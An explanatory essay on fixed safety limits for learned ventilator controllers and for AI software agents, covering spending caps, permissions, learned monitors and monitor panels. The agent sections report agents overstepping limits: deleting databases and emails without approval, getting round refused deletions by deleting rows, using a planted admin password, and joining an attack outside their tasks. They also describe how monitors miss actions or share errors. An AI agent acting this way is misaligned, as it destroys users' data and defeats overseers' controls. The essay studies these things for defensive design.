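The EU's AI Act defines a safety component as one that performs a safety function or whose failure endangers people or property. An AI system is high-risk if it is a safety component of a product that an outside body must assess under certain EU laws, including the one for medical devices. A learned controller in an intensive care ventilator would almost certainly be high-risk. The manufacturer would then have to manage risks, allow for human oversight and show that the system is accurate and robust.

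The EU AI Act allows manufacturers to achieve robustness through technical redundancy, which may include backup or fail-safe plans, but it does not require a non-learned safeguard. Unlike IEC 62304, it gives no explicit credit for an outside safeguard when classifying an AI medical device. The Act's robustness requirements do not yet apply to AI in medical devices. The version adopted in 2024 set a date of August 2027, which the European Commission later proposed postponing.

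The EU Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, gives designers a clearer reason to keep learning out of the safety layer. It mainly covers equipment such as factory machines and robots, while ventilators come under medical device law. An outside body must assess any safety function that uses machine learning and has "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". A conventional safety function around a learned controller is not in that category. Lawyers and engineers still disagree about whether a network that stops learning before sale counts as self-evolving.

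The regulation also requires that a machine with self-evolving behaviour not act beyond its defined task and movement space, and that people be able to correct it at any time to keep it safe. A manufacturer could meet the first requirement with a fixed mechanical stop or an independent monitor, much as a ventilator designer uses a relief valve. The permitted space is easy to draw for a robot arm, but for a ventilator someone would first have to define which combinations of pressure, volume and time are safe for the patient.

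## Which harms happen inside the limits?

Wiedemann and Arroliga recall in *Acute respiratory distress syndrome* that, before 2000, the consensus among intensive care doctors was that a patient was safe while the plateau pressure stayed below 35 cmH2O, whatever the tidal volume. The ARDS Network trial, which both of them worked on, showed that this rule was wrong. A learned controller can also injure patients while working correctly and staying within every limit.

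### The ARDS Network trial

*Ventilation with lower tidal volumes as compared with traditional tidal volumes* (2000) reports a trial that enrolled patients at ten American hospitals between March 1996 and March 1999. Patients started on breaths of either 12 mL/kg or 6 mL/kg, and doctors aimed to keep the plateau pressure at or below 50 cmH2O in the first group and 30 cmH2O in the second. The researchers had planned for 1,000 patients but stopped after 861. Of the patients on larger breaths, 39.8% died, compared with 31.0% of those on smaller ones, which is about one extra death for every 11 patients on larger breaths.

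Suppose a patient has a predicted weight of 70 kg, a compliance of 30 mL/cmH2O and a PEEP of 5 cmH2O. A breath of 6 mL/kg (420 mL) gives a plateau pressure of 420/30 + 5 = 19 cmH2O, and a breath of 12 mL/kg (840 mL) gives 840/30 + 5 = 33 cmH2O.

| | 6 mL/kg | 12 mL/kg |
|---|---|---|
| Tidal volume (mL) | 420 | 840 |
| Plateau pressure (cmH2O) | 19 | 33 |
| Peak pressure (cmH2O) | 21 | 37 |
| Alarm set to 40 cmH2O | Silent | Silent |
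| Spring valve set to 80 cmH2O | Shut | Shut |

(The peak assumes a one-second inspiration and a resistance of 5 cmH2O per litre per second.)

The example is realistic, since mean plateau pressures in the trial's first three days were 25 and 33 cmH2O. Even the 35 cmH2O default limit on British emergency ventilators would have allowed the larger breath. An alarm for excessive volume could have detected it, but a clinician who prescribes 840 mL will set the alarm above that volume.

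Other signs were reassuring too. Patients on larger breaths had carbon dioxide levels of 35 to 40 mmHg, around the usual target of 40, and the death rates separated only gradually over 28 days. Wiedemann and Arroliga think that overstretched lungs release inflammatory molecules, which spread through the blood and damage other organs. Only about 16% of deaths in this syndrome come from respiratory failure, and a pressure sensor in the breathing tube cannot detect the failure of other organs, such as the kidneys.

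A single hospital would also not easily notice the difference in its own results. If it treated 100 such patients a year, it would expect 31 deaths on the smaller breaths and 40 on the larger, but chance alone commonly moves the yearly total by about 5. It took a randomised trial to separate the effect of the setting from chance.

However, the trial compared only two volumes. *Is the Current Management of Severe Sepsis and Septic Shock* points out that the trial shows 12 mL/kg is harmful, but not that 6 mL/kg is right for everyone.

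### Patients unlike the training data

A learned controller can be accurate for the patients in its records and wrong for patients who differ from them. Engineers call this difference *distribution shift*. Yu and colleagues tested DDQN, a common learning method that has no penalty for unfamiliar choices. For patients unlike those in its training data, DDQN predicted total rewards above 1, the theoretical maximum. On simulated patients, it met the oxygen, carbon dioxide and pressure limits at the same time in 22% of cases, half as often as the clinicians' settings did.

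Hospitals also differ in how they set PEEP. Intensive care doctors at Aachen set it between 9 and 13 cmH2O in more than half of the two-hour periods that Yu's team examined. The team's own controller, trained on American records, usually chose 5 to 10 cmH2O for American test patients. These figures don't show which range is better, but a controller that kept to its usual range at a new hospital would not set off a pressure alarm.

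Yousuf and colleagues excluded children from the training data, along with anyone ventilated for less than four hours and anyone whose record lacked a required measurement, such as a blood clotting test. The last exclusion probably over-represents patients whose doctors were worried enough to order a full set of tests.

### A reward that stands in badly for health

Rewarding a program for patient survival gives it little information about any single decision, because a strong patient may survive poor ventilation and a very sick one may die despite the best care. The program then links settings to outcomes they didn't cause, which *medR* (2026) calls "superstitious learning." In the paper's tests on sepsis and ventilation records, a reward based only on deaths gave the lowest return in both tasks.

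Yousuf's team measured the same weakness in IntelliLung by checking whether the program assigned higher values to periods of treatment in which oxygen, blood acidity and other measurements stayed in their safe ranges. With a reward based on mortality, the correlation was −0.04, which is effectively zero. Adding an hourly reward for staying in those ranges raised it only to 0.04, because the large mortality reward at the end outweighed the hourly ones. Replacing mortality with ventilator-free days and spreading that reward over every hour raised the correlation to 0.37, which is still modest.

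The improved reward would also do little to distinguish the two groups in the ARDS Network trial. It gives the maximum score for any carbon dioxide level between 28 and 55 mmHg, so both groups would score the same on that measure. The program can choose tidal volumes from 3 to 12 mL/kg, which includes the trial's more harmful setting. Ventilator-free days should still favor the smaller breaths, but patients averaged 12 such days on them and 10 on the larger ones, with a standard deviation of 11 days in each group. Detecting a two-day difference would take hundreds of otherwise comparable patients.

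Better oxygen levels can be just as misleading. Critical Care Reviews describes a trial in which higher PEEP raised the ratio of blood oxygen to inspired oxygen from 168 to 220 on the first day, without improving survival. A controller rewarded for that ratio would have learned to raise PEEP. The problem extends beyond ventilation. *A Unified Benchmark for Dynamic Medical Treatment Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that a treatment policy's effectiveness and safety need not improve together.

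Leaving out an option can distort a controller's behaviour as much as a bad reward can. In *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018) trained a program whose only decision was when to put patients on a ventilator. It chose ventilation noticeably more often than clinicians did. The program had learned to recognise patients who needed more care, and ventilation was the only care it could give. When the researchers added fluids and blood pressure drugs to its choices, the overuse disappeared.

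### Records in which the sickest get the most treatment

Doctors treat sicker patients more aggressively, and sicker patients die more often. A program that learns from the records may therefore estimate that the treatment raises the risk of death. Statisticians call this *confounding*. In the invented example below, high PEEP lowers the death rate in both severe and mild cases.

| Patients | Deaths with high PEEP | Deaths with low PEEP |
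|---|---|---|
| Severe cases | 32 of 80 (40%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| Mild cases | 2 of 20 (10%) | 12 of 80 (15%) |
| All patients | 34 of 100 (34%) | 22 of 100 (22%) |

High PEEP looks much worse when all patients are compared together, because doctors gave it mostly to the severe cases. If the records include severity, the program can compare patients who were equally ill. But doctors also act on things that nobody writes down, and no statistical test can prove that the records contain everything that mattered.

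Gottesman and colleagues found a related failure in records of 19,275 patients with sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Their program chose among 25 combinations of fluids and blood pressure drugs every four hours, and it tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Nearly all such patients in the records had received aggressive treatment, and many had died. There were almost no untreated ones for comparison, so the program rated minimal treatment as potentially better. A maximum dose limit would not have blocked these recommendations, because the doses were low.

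The usual checks can miss such errors. The same study scored survival as +100 and death as −100, with later outcomes counting for less. Clinicians' treatment scored about 30, and a policy under which nobody died would score about 50. A model built from the records estimated the learned policy's score at about 70, as if every patient would survive and leave intensive care sooner.

Another method avoids the model by using only patients whose doctors happened to do what the program would have done, but the number of matching patients shrinks with each decision. The average patient had 13 decisions, so if doctor and program agree on each one 80% of the time, only 0.8¹³, or 5.5%, of patients match throughout. That is about 212 of the 3,855 patients set aside for testing. At 50% agreement, the expected number is less than one.

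Researchers can run a learned policy on simulated patients and see harms that patient records don't reveal. *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2021) describes an experiment by Oberst and Sontag, who hid blood sugar and diabetes from a program learning to treat sepsis. Two standard methods rated the learned policy highly, but it performed poorly in the simulator. *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding* (2020) used the same simulator with a hidden factor that influenced who received antibiotics. Standard methods overrated the policies that gave antibiotics and underrated the one that didn't. The paper's partial remedy is to calculate the worst result consistent with an assumed amount of confounding. Its guarantee covers hidden influences on only one decision, but doctors make many decisions for a ventilated patient.

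### Working close against a limit

If a controller's reward rises with pressure, perhaps because higher pressure raises oxygen levels, the best-scoring policy raises the pressure until it reaches a limit. A ceiling that clinicians meant for rare cases then becomes the normal setting.

This removes the margin that protects patients when their condition changes. In the patient with a compliance of 30, a controller working up to a plateau of 30 cmH2O would deliver 750 mL. If compliance falls to 22, the next breath reaches 39 cmH2O, just below a 40 cmH2O alarm. A 420 mL breath would reach only 24. The ceiling may also be too high for some patients even if their condition doesn't change. If one patient in ten suffers injury above 27 cmH2O, a clinician whose patients usually plateau at 24 rarely harms those vulnerable patients, while a controller that always works at 30 harms all of them.

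None of the ventilation studies above measured this behaviour directly, but a trial with human doctors suggests how dangerous it could be. The French LIVE trial sorted patients by whether their lung damage was focal, with some regions collapsed and others nearly normal, or more evenly spread. Doctors used high PEEP for spread damage. *The paradox of mechanical ventilation* (Rouby and Constantin, 2026) reports that they raised it until the plateau pressure reached 30 cmH2O, a widely accepted upper limit. Nine patients with focal damage received this treatment because of a sorting mistake, and about 80% of them died, compared with 20% of focal patients who received moderate PEEP and lay face down. Nine patients are too few for a firm estimate, but the result is plausible because high PEEP can overstretch the healthy part of a focal lung.

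### Random faults and design errors

Springs weaken and sensors drift at different times in different machines. Engineers can count these *random faults*, estimate their rate and add a spare. Servicing also helps, because a worn part behaves differently from a new one.

A *design error*, like the firmware defect in the Luna G3 breathing machines, is present in every copy from the first day. Suppose a controller chooses breaths that are too large for a type of patient who makes up 2% of all patients. Across 10,000 ventilators in use, the error affects about 200 people at once. In a specialist hospital where 30% of patients are of this type, a patient is 15 times as likely to be affected. Because the rate depends on the mix of patients, a figure measured in one hospital may be useless in another.

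Training several controllers and comparing them could expose some errors. When Gottesman's team repeated one training method and changed only the random starting point, the new policies agreed with the first on just 26% of treatment choices. Such disagreement is a useful warning that the data don't settle which treatment to choose. But all the versions learn from the same records, so a hidden confounder can mislead them all. HybridEDAC, one of the IntelliLung programs, estimates its uncertainty from disagreement among several networks, yet its choices differed most from clinicians' among the three programs compared.

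A design error is easier to fix than worn springs because, once someone finds it, the manufacturer can correct every copy, while springs need replacing one by one. But the error is hard to find when its only symptom is a slightly higher death rate.

### Accidents in which every part works

Nancy Leveson, who investigated the Therac-25 accidents, argues in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) that many accidents come from interactions among parts that all work as specified. Making each part more reliable does not prevent these accidents. One of her examples is NASA's Mars Polar Lander, lost in 1999. The most likely explanation is that the leg sensors gave a brief false signal when the legs unfolded, which engineers knew could happen, and the software treated the signal as a touchdown and shut off the engines about 40 metres above the surface. The software met its written requirements, which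 didn't mention the false signal.

The same thing could happen on a ventilator. Suppose a mode aims for 420 mL at the lowest pressure that will deliver it, in a patient with a compliance of 35 mL/cmH2O. Stretching the lungs that far takes 12 cmH2O. If the patient is in pain and starts to pull in air with an effort of 6 cmH2O, the ventilator lowers its own pressure to 6 cmH2O. A learned controller might have a reward like the one Yu's team used, which rises as driving pressure falls and estimates driving pressure as peak pressure minus PEEP. The estimate has halved, so the reward improves, even though the lungs are stretching as far as before and the patient is tiring. The sensor, the mode and the controller have all worked as designed, and the pressure is further from its limit than before.

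Leveson proposes treating safety as a property of the whole system, including its staff, and asking which commands would be dangerous in which circumstances. That analysis would probably find the problem with the driving pressure estimate. But it relies on someone thinking of each circumstance, and a learned controller can create circumstances that nobody expected.

Defenders of fixed limits reply that a limit doesn't require anyone to foresee the cause of a harm. Rats ventilated at 45 cmH2O without PEEP died within half an hour. A ceiling below that pressure prevents the same exposure whether the cause is a stuck valve, a bad reward or an interaction that no analysis predicted. The injuries that can still happen develop more slowly, which gives staff some time to notice them. This is a good reason to keep the limits.

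But capping the worst outcome for one patient doesn't cap the total harm across patients. Suppose 1,000 patients each spend ten days on a ventilator. In the earlier example with some shared faults, control and protection failed together six times per million days. At that rate, the expected number of double failures among these patients would be 0.06. Treating the same patients with 12 mL/kg instead of 6 would cause about 88 extra deaths if the trial's results applied to them. A learned controller whose choices did a hundredth as much harm would cause about 0.9 deaths, 15 times the number of double failures. These figures suggest that most of the remaining danger may lie inside the limits. They don't justify removing the hardware limits, because double failures are so rare partly because those limits work.

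### Drawing a better envelope

A tighter or better-chosen limit would have caught the larger breath in the ARDS Network example. That breath has a driving pressure (plateau pressure minus PEEP) of 28 cmH2O, compared with 14 for the smaller breath. Rouby and Constantin recommend a tidal volume that keeps driving pressure to 10 to 15 cmH2O and still removes enough carbon dioxide. They argue that body weight is a poor guide to tidal volume because it reflects the size of a healthy lung. In very severe cases, less than a quarter of the lung still holds air, and 12 mL/kg into that quarter stretches it about as much as 48 mL/kg would stretch a whole lung.

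A driving pressure limit adapts to the patient, since the largest permitted breath is compliance × driving pressure. For a predicted weight of 70 kg and a limit of 15 cmH2O:

| Compliance (mL/cmH2O) | Largest breath (mL) | Largest breath (mL/kg) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 750 | 10.7 |
| 30 | 450 | 6.4 |
| 15 | 225 | 3.2 |

The last row shows why an envelope also needs a lower limit. The ARDS Network doctors never went below 4 mL/kg, or 280 mL for this patient. If that is the minimum, the two rules conflict unless doctors remove carbon dioxide another way.

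*The “respiratory envelope”, an aviation-inspired framework for patient tailored mechanical ventilation* (Meuwese, Oppersma and colleagues, 2026) proposes extending this to twelve dimensions. Five are settings that clinicians already choose or limit on most ventilators: tidal volume, PEEP, breathing rate, the ratio of inspiration to expiration, and oxygen concentration. Plateau pressure, driving pressure and compliance describe how the lungs respond. The rest are the pressure around the lungs, the function of the right side of the heart, the body's oxygen consumption, and time. The envelope would define which combinations are safe for a given patient at a given stage of illness, instead of checking each dimension against its own cut-off.

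The team, which includes doctors and an aerospace engineer from Delft University of Technology, took the idea from aviation. A *flight envelope* is the range of combinations of speed, altitude and load that an aircraft can withstand. Almost a third of West Germany's F-104 Starfighters crashed, killing 116 pilots, and loss of control was a major factor. Such losses led to systems that automatically keep an aircraft inside its envelope. For each new aircraft, engineers calculate and simulate the boundaries, then test pilots fly towards them from a known safe point.

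On a ventilator, computer models of the patient would update the envelope's boundaries as new measurements arrived. If the lungs stiffened, the largest safe breath would shrink. If doctors connected the patient to a machine that removes carbon dioxide from the blood, the smallest necessary breath would shrink, allowing gentler ventilation. Meuwese and colleagues expect the envelope to advise clinicians first and later to keep automatic ventilators, including AI-based ones, within it. They say that nobody has yet investigated the concept and that the cut-off values are unknown, so their diagrams have no units.

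### Does tailoring the limits help patients?

Several analyses support the idea that safe settings depend on how stiff the lungs are. *Effect of Lowering Vt on Mortality in Acute Respiratory Distress Syndrome* (2021) pooled 1,096 patients from five randomised trials and found a 93% probability that the benefit of smaller breaths varies with lung stiffness. In the stiffest lungs, there was an 82% chance that smaller breaths cut mortality by at least 5 percentage points, compared with 29% in the least stiff. In 1,158 patients with brain injuries, Grieco et al. (2026) found that larger breaths were associated with fewer deaths when the lungs were less stiff, but not when they were stiff. Doctors chose the breath sizes in that study, so confounding could explain some of the pattern.

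Results for less stiff lungs conflict. *Time-Controlled Adaptive Ventilation (TCAV)* cites an analysis in which raising the tidal volume was associated with more deaths in patients with stiff lungs (42% against 29%) and fewer in patients with less stiff lungs (21% against 37%). But when Wiedemann and Arroliga divided 502 of the ARDS Network patients by lung stiffness, lower tidal volumes were associated with fewer deaths in both groups. Safety limits that allowed 10.7 mL/kg in less stiff lungs would rely on the first analysis.

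Trials of tailored ventilation have been disappointing so far. *Effect of a driving pressure-limiting strategy* (2025) tested such a strategy in patients with severe lung injury from pneumonia and found no difference in ventilator-free days, according to ATS Conference News' *Second clinical year in review session explores practice changing findings*. *Intraoperative Driving Pressure-Guided High PEEP vs Standard Low PEEP* studied 1,435 adults having abdominal surgery, and choosing PEEP by driving pressure did not reduce their lung complications, according to OR Manager's *New findings on intraoperative ventilation* (2025). Both trials tested a particular way of adjusting PEEP, so they don't rule out a better envelope, but they show that a measurement can predict harm without being a good target.

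*Personalised mechanical ventilation tailored to lung morphology versus low positive end-expiratory pressure* (2019), the report of the LIVE trial, found no overall difference in deaths between 196 patients whose settings were tailored to their type of lung damage and 204 with standard settings. But doctors had misjudged the type in 21% of cases, and among those patients, 65% died with tailored settings and 32% with standard ones. If tailoring to the wrong type caused that 33-point difference, tailoring would have to reduce deaths among correctly classified patients by 8.8 percentage points to offset the harm, as large a reduction as in the ARDS Network trial.

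Better measurement lowers that threshold. In *Personalized mechanical ventilation guided by lung ultrasound in patients with ARDS*, a pilot study published in December 2025, doctors misjudged 8 of 68 usable scans, or 11.8%. At that rate, the break-even gain falls to 4.4 points. However, another 12 scans were too poor to assess. The experts also disagreed among themselves in six of the eight misjudged cases, so for some patients there may be no clear answer to measure against.

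### What each added dimension costs

A plain pressure limit needs only one reading, while the respiratory envelope needs several quantities that a ventilator doesn't normally measure. Doctors estimate the pressure around the lungs with a balloon in the esophagus and assess the heart with occasional ultrasound. If twelve inputs were each accurate enough 95% of the time, independently of one another, all twelve would be accurate enough only 54% of the time.

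Data also become sparse quickly as dimensions are added. Dividing each of the 12 dimensions into five levels gives 5¹², or about 244 million, combinations. IntelliLung's records cover 1.25 million hours of ventilation, about one hour for every 195 combinations. A model has to estimate the rest, so the envelope relies on the same guesswork about unfamiliar patients that makes learned controllers hard to trust.

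Aircraft makers can test one aircraft and apply the result to others of the same design, but each patient's envelope is different and changes with the illness. No doctor can explore its edge the way a test pilot does. Meuwese and colleagues propose to check the simulated boundaries against observational data, but in such records the sickest patients receive the most aggressive treatment. If the controller is trained on the same records, its mistakes may fall inside the envelope.

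An envelope would not be safe even if it could only tighten the fixed limits. In the LIVE trial, 31 patients with widespread lung damage received low PEEP and breaths of 8 mL/kg because doctors had misjudged the damage as focal. Rouby and Constantin report that about 60% of these patients had died by day 28. The lower PEEP had moved them further from the pressure ceiling, so lowering the ceiling would not have helped them.

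## Does the ventilator analogy hold for AI agents that act through software?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through software tools. It can write and run code, send messages, or change the servers and databases that a company rents in the cloud. As with a learned ventilator controller, engineers can limit it from outside. A relief valve works on a ventilator because of four conditions:

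1. The harm tracks one quantity that the valve can measure, the pressure.
2. Someone can choose a safe bound for that quantity beforehand.
3. The valve acts faster than the harm develops.
4. The controller cannot alter the valve.

The ARDS Network trial showed that even on a ventilator, pressure reflects only part of the harm. With software agents, all four conditions can fail.

### Limits that work much as a valve does

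Some limits on agents meet the conditions, at least for the harm they address. They act outside the model, so they work the same way regardless of why the model takes an action.

| Limit | What it bounds | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Spending cap | The bill | Harm that costs little |
| Rate limit | The number of actions per hour | A single bad action |
| Read-only permission | Changes and deletions | Leaks of what the agent reads |
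| Network isolation | Contact with outside systems | Damage inside the isolated system |
| Power or access cut-off | Further actions | Effects of actions already taken |

For example, a mail server that accepts at most ten messages an hour from an agent will send no more than 80 in an eight-hour night, but one of those messages could still contain every customer's address.

Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026), in *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, measured how much restricting permissions helps. They gave small language models routine tasks with hidden hazards on nine database systems. Some agents had the default access, usually with an administrator's rights. Others could change data but, on most systems, could not delete whole tables or databases. On Valkey, the restriction cut the share of trials in which agents permanently lost original records from 11.1% to zero, because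 nearly all the losses had come from commands that wipe a whole database. On PostgreSQL, the share stayed at 4.9%, because most losses came from commands that the restricted agents could still use. The test also exaggerated the benefit on Valkey by keeping live data in the database that every connection opens by default, which made it easy to wipe by mistake.

Limits on software agents can have latent faults too. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner left a test environment connected to the internet. A missing network block, like a stuck relief valve, is easy to overlook. Engineers can check for it by regularly trying to reach an outside address from inside the environment, with an alarm if the attempt succeeds.

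### An agent with a $50 spending cap

Suppose a company lets an agent fix bugs in its online shop and prepays $50 for the agent's calls to a language model. The model's provider refuses further calls once the credit runs out. Because the provider enforces the cap on its own servers, the agent's software cannot override it.

The cap works well against a retry loop, where an agent repeats a failing step. If each call costs 25 cents and takes 5 seconds, a loop costs $180 an hour, or $1,800 over a ten-hour night. The cap ends it after 200 calls, or about 17 minutes. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) collects 63 confirmed overruns from public bug reports, the largest with a reported loss of about $2,150. Retry loops were the largest group in Khan's wider collection of 110 reports. Khan chose projects partly because they had such problems, so the collection shows that overruns recur but not how common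 they are.

The company can measure this harm directly and knows how much it can afford to lose. Stopping the spending in time is harder, because the price of a call depends on the length of the model's answer and isn't known until the call ends. Sharing a budget among agents makes this worse. If $1 remains and 20 agents check the balance at the same moment, each may see enough for a $1 call, and together they could spend $20. When Khan tested this kind of race, a shared counter with no coordination exceeded its cap in all 30 runs, while one that made the agents take turns never exceeded it.

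Software can avoid overspending by reserving a cautious estimate of each call's cost and refunding the unused part afterwards. Khan's default method reserves four to six times the actual cost. At five times, each 25-cent call ties up $1.25, so 40 simultaneous calls would reserve the whole $50 while costing only $10. The estimate can still be too low for models whose hidden reasoning is billed, because the usual limit on answer length does not cover that reasoning.

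A software budget limit can fail even when it relies on simple arithmetic. *Concordat* (2026) describes a toolkit that subtracts any amount an agent passes to another agent from the first agent's budget. An early version accepted negative amounts, so an agent with $50 that passed −$10 would have had $60 left. It also ignored an exhausted dollar budget. The next version fixed both faults.

A cap that works perfectly still covers only what the company pays for the model:

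| What the agent does | Cost of the model call | Does the cap bound the harm? |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats a failing call all night | $50 in total | Yes |
| Leaves a $20-an-hour server running for 60 hours | 25 cents | No, the $1,200 is on another bill |
| Runs a program that emails 5,000 customers the wrong price | 25 cents | No |
| Deletes the shop's database | 25 cents | No |
| Publishes a password | 25 cents | No |

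A separate cap on the cloud bill would limit the charges from the forgotten server. But lowering the model cap from $50 to $5 would still allow the agent 20 calls at 25 cents each, and it can delete the database with one. If losing the database would cost the shop $250,000, the harm would be a million times the price of that call.

### The same command can be harmless or ruinous

Pressure above a certain level is dangerous whatever produced it, but a command's effect depends on its target and on what the user wanted. In an anonymised case in *The Vulnerability With No CVE* (2026), two coding agents deleted tables from live databases. Both tables were temporary, and developers had just created them and meant to rebuild them, so the deletions did no harm. The same command run on a table of customer orders could have closed the business for a day.

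Kaya and colleagues used scripts to test the reverse mistake, in which a cleanup meant for a test copy runs on the live data. Neither restricted permissions nor a filter for dangerous commands stopped it, because deleting rows was an ordinary, permitted action. A company can prevent this particular mistake by giving the agent access only to the test copy, if the agent never needs the live data.

It is also hard to write a rule that covers every form of an action. *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents* (2026) includes a rule against permanent deletion that has to exempt deletion commands appearing only in documentation. The rule counts emptying a file as deletion but leaves overwriting it with new content to a separate rule. This division matters because overwriting can destroy as much as deletion. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 207 reports of agents harming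 files and found that 44% involved harmful writes, including overwrites, and 39% involved deletions. Requiring a person's approval for each command does not fully solve this either. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) points out that such a rule cannot determine which files a command will delete.

Sometimes the user has not decided what the bound should be. In one of Kaya's tasks, the instruction was to remove everything except a list of tables that the application used, but the list left out a backup copy of the orders. On three of the database systems, agents with default access deleted protected records in 81 to 83% of trials. They were following the instruction, but a careful colleague would probably have asked about the backup first.

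### Harm before anyone can react

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites a practitioner's report that an agent deleted a live database in nine seconds. Nobody watching a log could reliably step in that fast, but a permission check can block a command before it runs. In this respect it is better than a ventilator's relief valve, which opens only after the pressure has risen.

The same credentials gave access to both the database and its backups, an example of common-cause failure. Kaya and colleagues describe what is almost certainly the same incident, at a company called PocketOS in April 2026. They add that the cloud provider later recovered the data from its own backups and changed its system to delay deletions. A 24-hour delay, for example, gives staff a day to cancel a deletion. ClickHouse, one database system in their study, lets users restore a deleted table for 480 seconds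 by default. Someone who notices the deletion after those eight minutes is too late to recover the table, like a nurse who arrives after the patient's oxygen has run out.

Backups extend that time much further. The team ran a library of scripted mistakes on four database systems. Without preparation, 15 to 18 of the mistakes on each system permanently destroyed protected records. With each vendor's minimum recommended backup, none did. The team made the backups just before the mistakes, with no ordinary changes in between, so the result shows that the recommended methods work but not how much a company would recover if its records were constantly changing.

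Backups can't reverse a leak. About 17% of the 207 file incidents exposed secrets such as passwords. Although a company can cancel a leaked password, it can't take back a customer's medical record once a stranger has read it. A safety limit therefore has to prevent leaks, for example by blocking the agent's access to records it doesn't need.

### When an agent treats a limit as an obstacle

Unlike gas at a relief valve, an agent may respond to a limit by looking for another way to reach its goal. In Kaya's free-space task, the database sometimes refused to let an agent empty or delete a table. The agent then deleted rows from the same table in 6 of 36 trials on PostgreSQL and 8 of 36 on MySQL. It was probably trying to finish its task, and the permissions allowed the second command. In 24 of 4,032 trials with restricted permissions, agents used an administrator's password that the researchers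 had left in a table.

Those were small models, and more capable agents have gone further. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that OpenAI agents joined an attack on another company in July 2026 even though they recognised that it was outside their assigned tasks.

An instruction in the agent's own memory is a weak limit. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* recounts how an agent deleted a user's emails without approval. The user said this happened because the agent lost her instruction to wait when it summarised its conversation history. Kaya and colleagues describe three incidents in which companies recovered deleted databases from a layer that the agent could not reach. PocketOS used its provider's backup, and in another incident Amazon's support staff found an internal copy.

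A software limit is harder to keep out of a controller's reach than a spring valve. An engineer can inspect a spring and see that no command will change its setting, but permission systems and networks are complicated software, and a capable agent may find a flaw that their designers missed. The fourth condition therefore depends partly on the agent's abilities, and a limit that held for last year's model needs to be retested with a new one.

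### Monitors that can judge meaning

A *learned monitor* is a model that reviews an agent's proposed actions and decides which to allow. Unlike a fixed limit, it can take the user's request into account.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a monitor for the company's coding agent. Fixed rules allow edits inside the project and actions that can't change anything, such as reading files. A fast check screens all other actions and is tuned to block when in doubt. A slower check then reasons step by step about the actions the fast one flagged. The monitor sees the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so that the agent can't persuade it to make a bad decision.

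In Anthropic's tests, the monitor wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what users had authorised. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the monitor had identified the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had agreed to. At these rates, if a company's agents took 100,000 actions a day and ten were dangerous, the monitor would block about 400 harmless actions and miss nearly two dangerous ones each day.

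A person who checks every action may catch fewer dangerous ones than an automated monitor does. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command among ordinary requests for approval. The testers caught 13.6% of these commands, and the monitor caught 89%. Testers blocked about 17% early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more requests. They were not working on their own projects, so an engineer protecting a real database might be more careful. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result because it sells the product. It still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

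A learned monitor may share the agent's weaknesses. Anthropic's monitor and the agent both run on Claude models, so both may misread the same vague request. The 17% miss rate already includes some shared errors, because the 52 actions came from real sessions with Claude, but a new agent could make different mistakes. Training and written instructions can reduce these errors, but neither makes the monitor as predictable as a database that refuses every deletion.

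The two kinds of safeguard can also work together. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes isolated test environments with a classifier that can block an action, end the task and alert a person.

### A panel of monitors with a fixed gate

Monitors that differ from one another may be less likely to make the same mistake. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (He and Yu, 2026) proposes a panel of such monitors for agents that manage cloud systems. The agent has no credentials to make changes itself, so it submits a proposal listing the changes, the conditions that must hold afterwards (for example, that a usable backup exists) and the evidence it relied on.

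The system then scores the proposal's risk from 0 to 1:

**risk = 1 − (1 − base risk) × (1 − η × uncertainty)**

The base risk is the highest of three scores. The first is the share of the system that the change affects multiplied by the level of privilege it needs, the second is how irreversible the change is, and the third is how sensitive the data are. Using the highest score instead of the average prevents low data sensitivity from lowering the score of an irreversible deletion. Uncertainty rises when evidence is missing or out of date, and η sets how much uncertainty adds to the risk. With η at 0.4 and an uncertainty of 0.5, a base risk of 0.2 becomes 0.36 and one of 0.9 becomes 0.92.

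Riskier proposals go to larger panels of monitors, which had two, four or seven members in the tests. The monitors use different models and have different roles, such as security auditor or database administrator. They have read-only access to information about the system. A monitor's vote counts for more if it has been reliable in the past, and some roles can veto a proposal. A gate with no learned components checks the signed votes and makes the change only if they satisfy the rules.

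He and Yu compared the panel with simpler methods on invented proposals:

| Method | Unsafe proposals approved | Safe proposals rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 34.7% | 2.1% |
| Agent reviewing its own proposal | 18.5% | 8.7% |
| Panel using one model | 21.0% | 6.8% |
| Mixed panel | 0.3% | 3.1% |

A panel of copies of one model approved slightly more unsafe proposals than an agent reviewing its own work. The mixed panel's 0.3% is 2 of 600 trials, with 120 unsafe proposals tested five times each. The result is impressive, but the researchers generated the proposals from templates, and real systems may make mistakes that no template covers. The comparison also favours the panel over the fixed rules, because the rules did not see the agent's evidence.

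The researchers then simulated how correlated errors among the monitors would affect the panel. It approved 0.1% of unsafe proposals when errors were independent and 8.4% when they were fully correlated. John Knight and Nancy Leveson found correlated errors in separately written programs, and a panel of language models can have them for similar reasons.

He and Yu guarantee that no change can happen without valid votes, as long as every change has to pass through the gate and nobody has stolen its keys. They do not claim that every approved change is safe. Their method estimates how often pairs of monitors fail together, so it could miss a weakness that appears only when three or more fail at once. Text hidden in the agent's evidence could mislead monitors, and an update to a model could make its reliability score outdated. The panel takes a median of 1.45 to 4.12 seconds per decision, which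 is acceptable before deleting a database but too slow for a system that makes thousands of decisions a second.

### Checking the result instead of the reasoning

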